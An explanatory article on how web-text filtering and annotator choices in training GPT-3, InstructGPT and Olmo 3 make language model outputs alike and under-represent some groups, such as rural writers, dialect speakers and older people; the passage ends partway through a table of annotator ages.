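# How web text and crowdsourced labels make language model outputs alike and leave some groups' views out

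## How a chat model learns from web text and from paid annotators

A chat model is a computer program that answers typed requests in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, which is a very large set of numbers called parameters. A developer adjusts these parameters over trillions of words of text, mostly from public web pages, until the program predicts well what comes next. The developer then adjusts them further, using example conversations and judgements about which of two answers is better. Annotators are people paid to write, label or compare texts, and crowd workers are annotators whom a developer hires through an online platform.

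Critics say that different models built this way give much the same answers, and that those answers match some people's views better than others'. The groups they think the models miss include older people and people without degrees. Both complaints concern whose words and judgements go into the training.

### From web pages to a chat assistant

Companies seldom publish everything about how they train a model, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. But the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released its Olmo 3 family of models along with the training data from every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The version for everyday chat is called Olmo 3 Instruct.

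Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the token the writer used, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the writer's token more probable. It maximises the sum of $\log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1})$, the log-probability of each token $u_i$ given the $k$ tokens before it. That sum has no term for whether a sentence is true or whose opinion it expresses. Wording that appears more often has more influence, so people who write a lot in public shape the model more than people who don't. This stage produces a base model.

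The training text for Olmo 3 contained 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive that most large training corpora draw on, made up 76.1 percent of the tokens. Academic PDFs added 13.6 percent and program code about 7 percent. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together supplied only 0.04 percent.

Most of the archive never reached the model. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents and removed spam, adult sites, pages of the wrong length and everything their software did not recognise as English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates reduced this to 9.7 billion. They then applied a quality filter, a classifier that scores each page. Its examples of good text were answers from a Reddit forum for plain explanations and several collections of chatbot instructions and conversations, so a high score means,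 roughly, that a page reads like a helpful explanation. They included the best pages up to seven times and dropped low-scoring ones. Automated filters can also remove legitimate text in particular dialects, such as African American English, an example given by van Duijn and colleagues.

Nobody counted the people who wrote these billions of documents. There must be many millions of them, but they wrote in English, on public pages that passed a filter. A shorter training stage follows, on 100 billion tokens chosen mainly to improve mathematics, coding and question answering. More than half of those tokens come from sources labelled synthetic, which generally means that another model wrote or rewrote the text.

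Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant by training it on example requests paired with answers. Olmo 3 Instruct was trained on about 2.15 million of these pairs. About 302,000 of the requests, or 14 percent, came from WildChat, a record of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Most of the others are exercises in mathematics, coding, logic or the use of software tools. Models wrote most of the answers, and the team replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in older data sets with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Ordinary people therefore contributed mostly questions at this stage, and these came from at most a few hundred thousand people, many of whom were already using ChatGPT. The developers also used their own judgement to filter out examples whose reasoning they considered to reflect Chinese political values too heavily.

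Preference training pushes the assistant towards answers that people like better. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare several answers to the same request. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices, then uses its scores to steer the chat model. This lets the developer apply the preferences of a small number of people to many new answers. OpenAI relied on a few dozen annotators for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs of better and worse answers.

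Olmo 3 Instruct's developers trained it with the newer method on 259,922 requests, and no paid annotator chose the better answers. For many pairs, they always counted the answer from a large model (Qwen3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba) as better than the answer from a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B. For others, they used a GPT model as the judge. Developers increasingly replace annotators with models in this way, according to van Duijn and colleagues. Human judgement still enters indirectly, through the people whose judgements were used to train the judge, so developers who use the same judge also take on the same people's preferences.

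The later stages use far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pretraining text of the smaller Olmo 3 model at 23.7 terabytes and the data for all later stages at 180 gigabytes, a ratio of about 130 to 1. But this smaller amount of data has a large influence. A base model continues text, and the later stages train it to answer questions reliably and determine much of how it answers.

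### Two claims that can come apart

The complaint that outputs are alike can refer to within-model repetition, where one model gives near-identical answers when a user asks it the same open question many times, or to between-model similarity, where different models give near-identical answers to that question.

The complaint about whose views the outputs match concerns representativeness, which is how close a model's opinion distribution is to that of a group of people. The group's distribution is the share of its members who pick each option on a survey question, and the model's is the probability it assigns to each option.

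An invented example shows how far these can diverge. A town of 100 adults has some money to spend. Of the 80 adults under 65, 30 want cycle lanes, 30 want a sports hall and 20 want a nursery. The 20 older residents all want a clinic. Someone asks six chat models, many times each, what the town should do.

| Answer | Residents | Models A, B and C (each) | Model D | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
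| Cycle lanes | 30% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sports hall | 30% | 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nursery | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Clinic | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Models A, B and C are interchangeable, and their answers split exactly as the town's do. They still don't reflect its older residents, since four in five of their answers are ones that nobody over 65 gave. Calling a model "representative" therefore means little without naming the group it represents. Models D, E and F never agree with one another, but each repeats itself endlessly, so a model can give repetitive answers that differ from those of other models. Despite these differences, a resident could consult all three for a year and never hear of a clinic.

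Researchers have mostly studied the two complaints separately. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) write that some researchers measure how much diversity models lose without identifying which perspectives go missing, while others study whose values appear in the answers but pay little attention to the range of topics covered. They add that sameness is not a fault in itself. Training that makes answers more accurate and less toxic will narrow the range of likely answers, and few users would object to that.

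### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a region that grows a single variety of crop can lose everything to one pathogen. The paper shows that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a comparable shock.

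In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates, with some error, using either its own recruiter or an algorithm that is available to both and more accurate than a recruiter. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest candidate still free on its list. If both use the algorithm, whichever firm goes second gets the second name on the shared list, mistakes included. A firm with its own recruiter gets a fresh opinion instead. When the two rankings are equally accurate, the second firm's average gain from independence is

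$$E\left[(\pi_1 - \pi_2)\cdot \mathbb{1}(\pi_1 \neq \sigma_1)\right]$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the true values of the firm's own first and second choices and $\sigma_1$ is the value of its rival's first choice. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two firms have different favourites and 0 when they don't. So the gain is positive as long as, in cases of disagreement, a list's first choice is still better on average than its second.

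Each firm may still want to switch to a more accurate algorithm. But a firm that switches also takes better candidates away from its rival, and it has no reason to take that loss into account. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on the rankings, for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt and that leaves them with worse hires overall.

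Applying the idea to chat models from different companies means extending it beyond a single algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extend it to systems that share components, such as training data or an underlying model. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that such systems will tend to fail the same people, an effect they call outcome homogenisation. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. Suppose two systems each fail 10 percent of applicants. If the failures were independent, 1 percent of applicants would be failed by both systems; if the actual share is 5 percent, the score is 5.

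Bommasani and colleagues tested the hypothesis on classifiers for German credit records and US census records. They trained the classifiers either on the same people's records or on different records from the same source. Sharing records generally raised the score while error rates stayed almost identical, so a check of accuracy alone would have missed the difference. On the census data, the effect appeared for individuals but hardly at all for racial groups, so the people whom similar systems fail together need not form any group a pollster would recognise. Sharing an underlying model gave mixed results. On photographs of faces, classifiers trained from scratch produced more homogeneous failures than classifiers built on a common model, the opposite of what they had predicted.

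There is fairly strong evidence that language models make similar errors on questions with a right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models agreed more when they shared a provider or architecture, but more accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and finds that their errors correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping web data, similar preference training and similar architecture as possible causes, but the correlations cannot distinguish between them, and some of the answers may have leaked into the training data. Open-ended questions have no wrong answers, so they need a different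 kind of test, such as the Infinity-Chat study's comparison of many models' answers.

Some researchers, including Raghavan himself, doubt that much harm follows. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) respond to the fear that a shared hiring algorithm will lock more people out of work. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without whether or not employers share an algorithm. For example, with three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, a given candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible orders under a shared ranking and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs under two separate rankings, which is a third in both cases. A shared algorithm also need not be worse for particular groups, because the effect depends on what one assumes about the biases of the available algorithms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026)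 likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

The argument about exclusion depends on the fixed number of jobs, however, and chatbot answers have no such limit. If every model leaves out the clinic, another minority view may not take its place, and the range of views that users meet can shrink. The objection that Hedden and Raghavan do find compelling applies more easily to chatbots. Relying on a single algorithm loses the benefit of many independent opinions and tends to favour known options over untried ones. They think combining many algorithms into one could solve this problem, but they are unsure whether this is practical.

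### Labelling as a survey

Shared components mainly help explain why outputs are alike, while survey research is more useful for understanding whose views a model picks up from its annotators. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, point out that a labelling task looks much like a web survey, in which people read a prompt and click one of a few answers. However, a pollster estimates what share of a population holds a view, while a developer wants patterns from which a model can predict labels for new items. Labellers also usually judge someone else's text instead of reporting on themselves, and they often continue until they choose to stop. The resemblance is closest in preference training, because "which of these answers is more helpful?" is an opinion question.

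A survey can go wrong as early as recruitment. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting skewed samples, defines the standard terms. Coverage error arises when the list from which a pollster draws people leaves out part of the population. Sampling error comes from chance in who is drawn, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Non-response error arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. A crowd-work platform covers only the people who have joined it, so hiring more of them reduces sampling error but not coverage error. Before recruiting, someone has to define the population, and *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) makes this the first duty of anyone who collects labels to capture a range of beliefs. It is not obvious whether the population for a chat model should be the people who use it or everyone it affects, and Eckman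 and colleagues leave that open.

Unrepresentative annotators skew the labels only when whatever draws them to the work also affects how they label. Eckman and colleagues imagine a keen cyclist, annoyed by cars in bike lanes, who is more likely to accept a job labelling photographs of parking violations and also more likely to see a violation in a doubtful one. The link may be weak when people are telling cats from dogs, but Eckman and colleagues expect it to matter when people judge whether a comment is toxic or which of two answers is better. Pollsters correct for known imbalances by weighting answers. If women answer more often than men, for example, each woman's answer counts for a little less. Developers could do the same, but only for characteristics they recorded, and many researchers never collect this information.

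Someone then has to combine the annotators' answers. Training data often leaves out the disagreement that a poll would show, such as 60 percent for and 40 percent against. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) describes the choice labelling teams face between keeping every label and merging them into one. Several practitioners told the researchers that they believed their items were genuinely ambiguous but still needed a single label.

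Merging annotators' labels can shrink a minority view even when the annotators perfectly represent the population. Suppose each person has a one-in-five chance of finding a certain kind of joke offensive, and five people drawn at random label each joke by majority vote. At least three of the five must object for a joke to be labeled offensive, which happens for about 6 percent of the jokes. The model then learns from data that labels about 6 percent of the jokes offensive, although about 20 percent of the individual judgments were "offensive." When a single model acts as judge, as in part of Olmo 3's preference training, it returns one verdict per comparison, so disagreement among people never enters the data.

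## GPT-3's training mix: Wikipedia, and whose web pages passed the filter

Developers choose a model's training text long before annotators compare its answers. GPT-3, which OpenAI later turned into InstructGPT, is a useful case because OpenAI described this choice in some detail. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) lists five sources of text, the weight given to each, and the filter used to pick pages from Common Crawl.

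### Five sources with unequal weights

| Source | Size (billion tokens) | Share of training text | Passes over the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

The shares add to 101 percent because of rounding. WebText2 consists of web pages that Reddit users linked to. A link had to earn at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of approval from other users, according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Brown and colleagues did not say where the books in Books1 and Books2 came from.

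The five sources hold 499 billion tokens, but training stopped at 300 billion, so the team had to choose what to repeat and what to leave out. If they had drawn on each source in proportion to its size, Common Crawl would have supplied 82 percent of the text, WebText2 about 4 percent and Wikipedia 0.6 percent. Instead, they repeated the sources they considered better. Training used the average Wikipedia page 3.4 times and the average filtered Common Crawl page 0.44 times, a ratio of about 7.7 to 1. (The rounded shares in the table give a slightly lower ratio, about 6.8.) More than half of the filtered Common Crawl text never appeared in training.

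Wikipedia was still a small part of the training text. Pages linked from Reddit made up about seven times as much, so Reddit's users had more influence than Wikipedia's editors over what GPT-3 learned from. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites figures showing that 71 percent of Reddit users in 2016 were men and 59 percent were aged 18 to 29. These users chose the pages, but other people, often professional journalists, wrote most of them. In OpenWebText, a public re-creation of the original WebText, 1 percent of the websites supplied 75 percent of the documents, and the top sites were the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times.

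### How the filter picked pages

Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from 41 monthly web crawls covering 2016 to 2019. They kept 570 gigabytes, about one eightieth.

To build the filter, OpenAI trained a logistic regression classifier to tell two sets of text apart. The first set contained WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of web books, which OpenAI treated as examples of good writing. The second contained unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. The classifier gives each word a positive or negative weight, adds up the weights for the words on a page and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Nobody judged individual pages, so a high score means only that the words on a page resemble those in the first set.

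The team scored every page in the crawl and then let chance decide, with the odds tilted heavily towards high scores. For a page with score $s$, the program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which most draws are small and a few are large, and kept the page if the number was greater than $1 - s$. With the setting they chose, the probability of keeping a page works out as

$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - s)^{-9}$$

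A page that scores 1 always stays. One that scores 0.9 has a 42 percent chance of staying, one that scores 0.5 has less than a 3 percent chance, and one that scores 0 has about a 1 in 500 chance. The team picked the exponent, 9, to match the spread of scores the classifier gave to WebText. They kept a few low-scoring pages so that the training data would include some text unlike the reference pile.

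Wikipedia supplied 3 percent of GPT-3's training text and was also part of the reference text that the filter compared every other web page with.

### Who writes Wikipedia

Wikipedia depends on largely volunteer editors (Pew Research Center, 2026). The most detailed breakdown of them in Wikipedia's own article, *Wikipedia community*, comes from a 2008 survey by the research institute UNU-MERIT. In that survey, 43,793 people said they contributed occasionally or regularly, of whom 86 percent were men and 13 percent were women. The age figures also include 81,677 people who only read the site. Half of this combined group were 22 or younger, and a quarter were over 30. Among contributors, 12 percent had finished only primary school and 33 percent only secondary school.

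So nearly half of the contributors had no degree, though many were probably too young to have one. The shortage of older people is clearer. The survey is too old to describe today's editors, but GPT-3 was trained on articles that had been accumulating since before it, so people who were editing in 2008 wrote some of its training text.

A survey also counts every editor once, although a relatively small number of people write most of the content. Gururangan and colleagues make this point in a review of earlier research, which also found that editors are less likely to come from rural areas and that articles about those areas are thinner. English Wikipedia covers the whole world, but mainly from an Anglo-American perspective. The ten people it mentions most often are seven US presidents, two important figures in Christianity, and Queen Victoria, the only woman. An opinion piece in The Signpost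 (July 2025), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, still found women "somewhat under-represented" in the English edition.

Editors can close gaps like these on the live site, but a model trained on an earlier copy will still have them. If editors add a thousand biographies of women the day after the copy is made, the model doesn't change. The copy also keeps mistakes that editors have since corrected and pages that authors have since deleted.

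All of C4, a corpus that Google researchers built for their T5 model, comes from a single crawl in April 2019. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) looked up a million of its web addresses in the Internet Archive and estimated that 92 percent of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues combined 104 crawls up to the end of 2024 and kept only the latest of any near-identical copies of a page. That replaces some outdated text, but the corpus still has a fixed end date.

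### What Common Crawl reaches

A filter can choose only among pages that the crawler has fetched. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) counts 194.9 billion Common Crawl page captures since 2008, and *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) puts each monthly release at roughly 2 to 3 billion addresses. About 45 percent of the pages are in English, far more than in any other language. *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (2024) suggests that this is because English speakers have been online in large numbers for longer, and because the crawler runs from the United States, so websites may send it their English version by default.

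Many English speakers are missing too. Dodge and colleagues traced the servers behind 175,000 pages in C4 and found that 51.3 percent of the pages were hosted in the United States. India, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations in the world, hosted only 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States. The figure was 0.1 percent for the Philippines, 0.06 percent for Pakistan and 0.03 percent for Nigeria. The real gap is probably smaller, because a server's location is a poor guide to where the writer is. A business in Lagos, for example, can rent a server in Virginia.

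A filter can't recover text that the web archive doesn't contain, and some people's words never become web pages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of state media articles taken from Common Crawl, warns that countries whose state media are mainly radio and television are under-represented or absent, and gives India as an example. Publishers that block crawlers are also missing, however many readers they have.

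### Whose pages the filters removed

Researchers can use school newspapers to test GPT-3's filter because they can match each school's address to census data. Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high schools. They rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description, using OpenWebText, Wikipedia and a large collection of e-books as the examples of good text. Their version correctly classified 91.7 percent of new test text.

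They scored every article, averaged the scores for each school and ran a regression on 968 schools to estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. A school's average score rose by about 0.01 for every 14-percentage-point increase in how urban its county was, for every 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees in its ZIP code, and for every doubling of local house prices. Larger schools also scored higher.

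Each effect is small, and together the characteristics explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools. But the effects add up, and the steep curve in GPT-3's rule magnifies them. The regression predicts an average score about 0.14 higher for a school in a wholly urban county than for one in a wholly rural county if the urban school has four times as many students, homes around it cost eight times as much, and 45 more of every 100 adults nearby have a degree. Under OpenAI's rule, an article that scores 0.39 has a 1.4 percent chance of being kept, about twice the 0.65 percent chance of one that scores 0.25.

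An article's topic affected its score more than where the student lived. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 0.35 higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 0.25 higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 0.05. A teenager's account of her own school is therefore less likely to pass the filter than her views on an election.

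These results are only indirect evidence about people without degrees. The writers were all school students, and the regression used the education of the adults who lived near them. The sample also covers only schools that built their news site on one popular template, which probably leaves out the poorest schools and some of the richest.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used software to extract what the owners said about their interests, occupations and countries. Three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. The researchers then ran ten filters on one other page from each site. For most of the filters, they examined which pages would be lost if a developer dropped the lowest-scoring 10 percent and which would remain if the developer kept only the top 10 percent. If scores were unrelated to occupation, every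 occupation would lose about 10 percent of its pages in the first case and keep about 10 percent in the second.

The rebuilt GPT-3 filter removed 33 percent of pages by home inspectors and 24 percent of those by real estate agents. When set to keep only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, it kept 38 percent of those by news correspondents and 37 percent of those by game developers. A filter that used only Wikipedia as its example of good text removed 20 percent of pages by people who called themselves "momma". Pages by people in less prestigious jobs scored lower on all five quality filters that scored pages by their resemblance to reference text, although the relationship was weak. Much of the difference between jobs came from subject matter, because the reference text includes plenty of news and entertainment but little about house repairs.

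Lucy and colleagues had expected filters to score organisations higher, since organisations can afford editors, but nearly all of the filters kept more pages by individuals, even on the same topic. A country's wealth made no significant difference. Pages from Asia did worse on the filters that check whether a page is in English, even after the researchers accounted for topic. Some of those pages mixed English with another language. In other cases, the software misclassified English as another language because the text contained local names.

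C4's makers also used a much cruder filter that deleted every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words. Someone had originally drawn up the list to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. By Dodge and colleagues' totals, the filter removed 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the tokens, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Only 31 percent of the deleted pages fell into groups that were mostly about sex. Others were about medicine, law or politics. Dodge and colleagues also read a sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found nothing offensive or sexual in 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" ones.

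The blocklist deleted 42 percent of the pages that an existing classifier labelled African American English, 32 percent of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2 percent of those it labelled white-aligned English. The classifier was trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. After filtering, white-aligned English made up 97.8 percent of C4 and African American English 0.07 percent.

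These removal rates are less reliable than they appear. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language, their term for the dialect, to read 1,054 texts that the same classifier had picked out of C4. Even among texts to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 90 percent, the readers found features of the dialect in only 23 percent. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. So the 42 percent includes a good deal of text that isn't African American English. However, Deas and colleagues also used a separate program to detect the dialect's grammar, such as "he be driving", and found that the blocklist reduced every feature the program tracked.

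They then tested 16 newer filters, which use trained models instead of word lists. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American Language than the English that white Americans typically write, but two of the other three used Wikipedia as an example of good text. A filter that favors text resembling Wikipedia can therefore disadvantage a home inspector without disadvantaging every group underrepresented among Wikipedia's editors.

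### Whether better models answer the complaint

Developers have good reasons to filter. The raw web is full of repeated privacy notices, stray computer code, pornography and hate speech. Brown and colleagues found that their filter improved the model's predictions on a range of text from other sources. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that in a direct comparison in German, a model trained on the pages a filter had rejected did worst. The gains from filtering can be large. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages that a classifier rated as educational, matched the score of one trained on a rival corpus, Matrix, with almost ten times fewer tokens. The test was MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

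Filtering can also protect the people whom a text claims to represent. Readers in Deas and colleagues' study judged that the blocklist had removed many texts that stereotyped African Americans, and that about a quarter of the dialect texts still in C4 also stereotyped them. Of the C4 texts in which they recognised the dialect, they thought 51 percent were probably not written by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. Keeping more of this material would increase the amount of dialect text without better representing the people who speak it.

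All of this supports having a filter, but the complaint is about which pages it drops. Dropping the pages from rural schools would be defensible if they scored low because they were less accurate or less well written. Gururangan and colleagues checked the GPT-3 filter against other measures of quality, and it did badly. Its scores showed no significant difference between 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, its scores barely tracked the examiners' marks (a correlation of 0.12) and depended far more on which question the student had answered. It also scored prize-winning poetry and plays lower than fan fiction. The filter's rejection of the school articles is therefore little reason to think they were worse.

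The benchmark gains are real, but they depend on what the benchmarks test. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines "quality" as a classifier's estimate of how useful a page will be for pretraining, which is itself a stand-in for benchmark results. A different filter can score best when researchers change the benchmark. In *SmolLM2* (2025), FineWeb-Edu gave better results on exam-style questions, while DCLM, a corpus selected to resemble chatbot instructions and plain explanations, did better on two tests of everyday common sense. A developer who tested how well a model understood rural teenagers or retired builders might keep yet another set of pages.

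Gururangan and colleagues also cite work from 2021 in which aggressive use of a GPT-3-style filter made models worse even by the usual measures of performance on later tasks. So the defence of filtering justifies removing spam, but it doesn't show that developers need to remove so much of what home inspectors and rural students write.

### What newer open corpora do differently

FineWeb-Edu's filter is based on a language model's ratings of educational value rather than on resemblance to Wikipedia. The developers had Llama 3, a model from Meta, rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier to copy the ratings and ran it over FineWeb, their larger corpus of web text. Keeping only pages that scored 3 or more left 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens (*GneissWeb*, 2025).

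This seems to have narrowed the range of writers further. Deas and colleagues estimated that 0.03 percent of documents in a sample of FineWeb were in African American Language, compared with 0.0009 percent of those in FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtieth of the share. The figure for RedPajama-v2, a corpus with relatively little filtering, was 0.18 percent. All three estimates rely on the same error-prone dialect classifier, so the differences between the corpora are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

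The change also didn't remove the advantage of writing like an encyclopedia. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave the original pages an average score of 1.19 and the rewritten ones 1.49, and 6 or 7 percent of the pages went from rejected to accepted. This is better evidence than a comparison of different people's pages, because only the presentation is supposed to change. The rewriting may have altered some content by accident, so the figures are approximate. Still, someone who knows a subject well but writes about it informally is at a disadvantage.

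Corpora with different names can also share a filter. *Apertus* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu and another corpus, DCLM-Edu, are overlapping parts of Common Crawl selected with the same classifier. Two developers who use one of them each may think their choices are independent and still leave out the same pages.

Ettinger and colleagues gave Wikipedia a much smaller role in training Olmo 3 than it had in GPT-3. They used 2.51 billion of their 3.69 billion Wikipedia and Wikibooks tokens, or about 0.7 of a pass, compared with 0.55 of a pass over their cleaned web pages. An average Wikipedia page therefore appeared about 1.2 times as often as an average web page, compared with 7.7 times for GPT-3. Some Wikipedia text may also come in through the crawl, since Wikipedia was one of the largest sources in C4, which consists entirely of crawled pages. Ettinger and colleagues instead favored the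 best web pages, which they repeated up to seven times.

The team also sorted web pages into 24 topics and ranked the pages within each topic into 20 tiers of quality, so a page about home repairs no longer has to outrank one about an election. This should weaken the preference for certain subjects that Lucy and colleagues found, although the team then adjusted how much of each topic to include, and they chose their benchmarks mainly to test science, medicine, mathematics and code. The ranking doesn't help people whose style or dialect scores low within a topic. For adult content, the team blocked websites by address, which is less blunt than deleting every page with a listed word. Other developers have also adopted graded ranking. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system with 20 tiers.

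Deas and colleagues' audit predates Olmo 3 but covers the corpora of the two earlier versions. African American Language made up 0.12 percent of documents in the first version's corpus and about 0.02 percent in the main corpus for the second. It made up 0.01 percent in DCLM, whose recipe Olmo 3's quality classifier follows. The share in Olmo 3 may well be low too, unless ranking within topics has raised it.

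The most recent audits look at the people a text mentions. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters over sentences from a 2024 crawl and studied the 72,659 that at least one filter flagged. In that set, C4's blocklist flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people, as well as 61.4 percent of those that mentioned women and 47.3 percent of those that mentioned men. These percentages don't show how often a filter removes such sentences from the web as a whole, because the set excludes sentences that all four filters passed. Another list, made up of slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged, but the researchers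 had deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

*SLAyiNG* (2025) examines queer slang in Dolma, the corpus used to train the first Olmo model. It finds that how well a model handled a term was related to the quality scores of the text containing it, but not to the toxicity scores. The paper suggests that quality filters might explain why such slang is scarce, so word lists and toxicity detectors may not be the main problem for slang.

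None of these audits of text filters measured writers' ages, so the claim that older people are missing from web text relies on who used Reddit in 2016 and Wikipedia in 2008. The closest evidence on filtering is a study, cited by Lucy and colleagues, of a filter for image-caption pairs. That filter excluded data from older women and younger men at higher rates.

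## InstructGPT's annotators: a few dozen people and the preferences they taught

Training on filtered web text made GPT-3 good at continuing text but poor at following requests. When someone asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing exercises instead of a story. OpenAI then hired people to write and rank answers, trained GPT-3 on their work and called the new model InstructGPT.

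In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that the annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By the annotators' own ratings, training on a few dozen people's judgements improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in size did. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the method fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the annotators and the researchers, rather than to "human values" in general.

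### How OpenAI chose its contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. OpenAI gave candidates a screening test to find people who would notice harmful answers and be sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups.

Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several answers to the same request. The researchers had done both tasks themselves and looked for roughly 75 percent agreement with their own judgements on each. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, with a cutoff of about 6. They then named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, and it hoped this question would help it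 assemble a team that collectively covered many groups. The cutoffs were soft, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively from anonymised records.

A test like this favours people who already judge answers much as the company's staff do, though the effect may have been small. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same two suppliers, did not screen them and used none of their work for training. The screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time and the unscreened ones 77.3 percent, so screening did not produce an unusually uniform team. The unscreened annotators also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened ones did.

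In another check, the researchers divided the annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. Accuracy was about 70 to 72 percent whether or not an annotator's choices were in the training data. This is good evidence that InstructGPT had not simply picked up the quirks of 40 individuals, but weak evidence about retired people or people without degrees, because all the annotators in these tests came from the same suppliers.

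The annotators were also following OpenAI's instructions, so some of the preferences they taught the model were the company's. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. It also told them to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions.

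Customers also had some influence, because they wrote most of the requests whose answers the annotators ranked. According to the longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI admitted most of these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

Annotators marked only 7.7 percent of the requests in the reward model's training data as asking for opinionated content and 1.1 percent as asking for a moral judgement. Far more were for things like stories, adverts and lists of ideas. The OpinionQA study tested whether InstructGPT's answers to political questions resemble some groups' views more than others'. If they do, the annotators probably taught the model this mostly indirectly, through what they liked in other kinds of answers.

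### What 19 survey replies can show

OpenAI sent its annotators a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied.

| Characteristic | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 | 26.3% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 47.4% |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 10.5% |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 10.5% |
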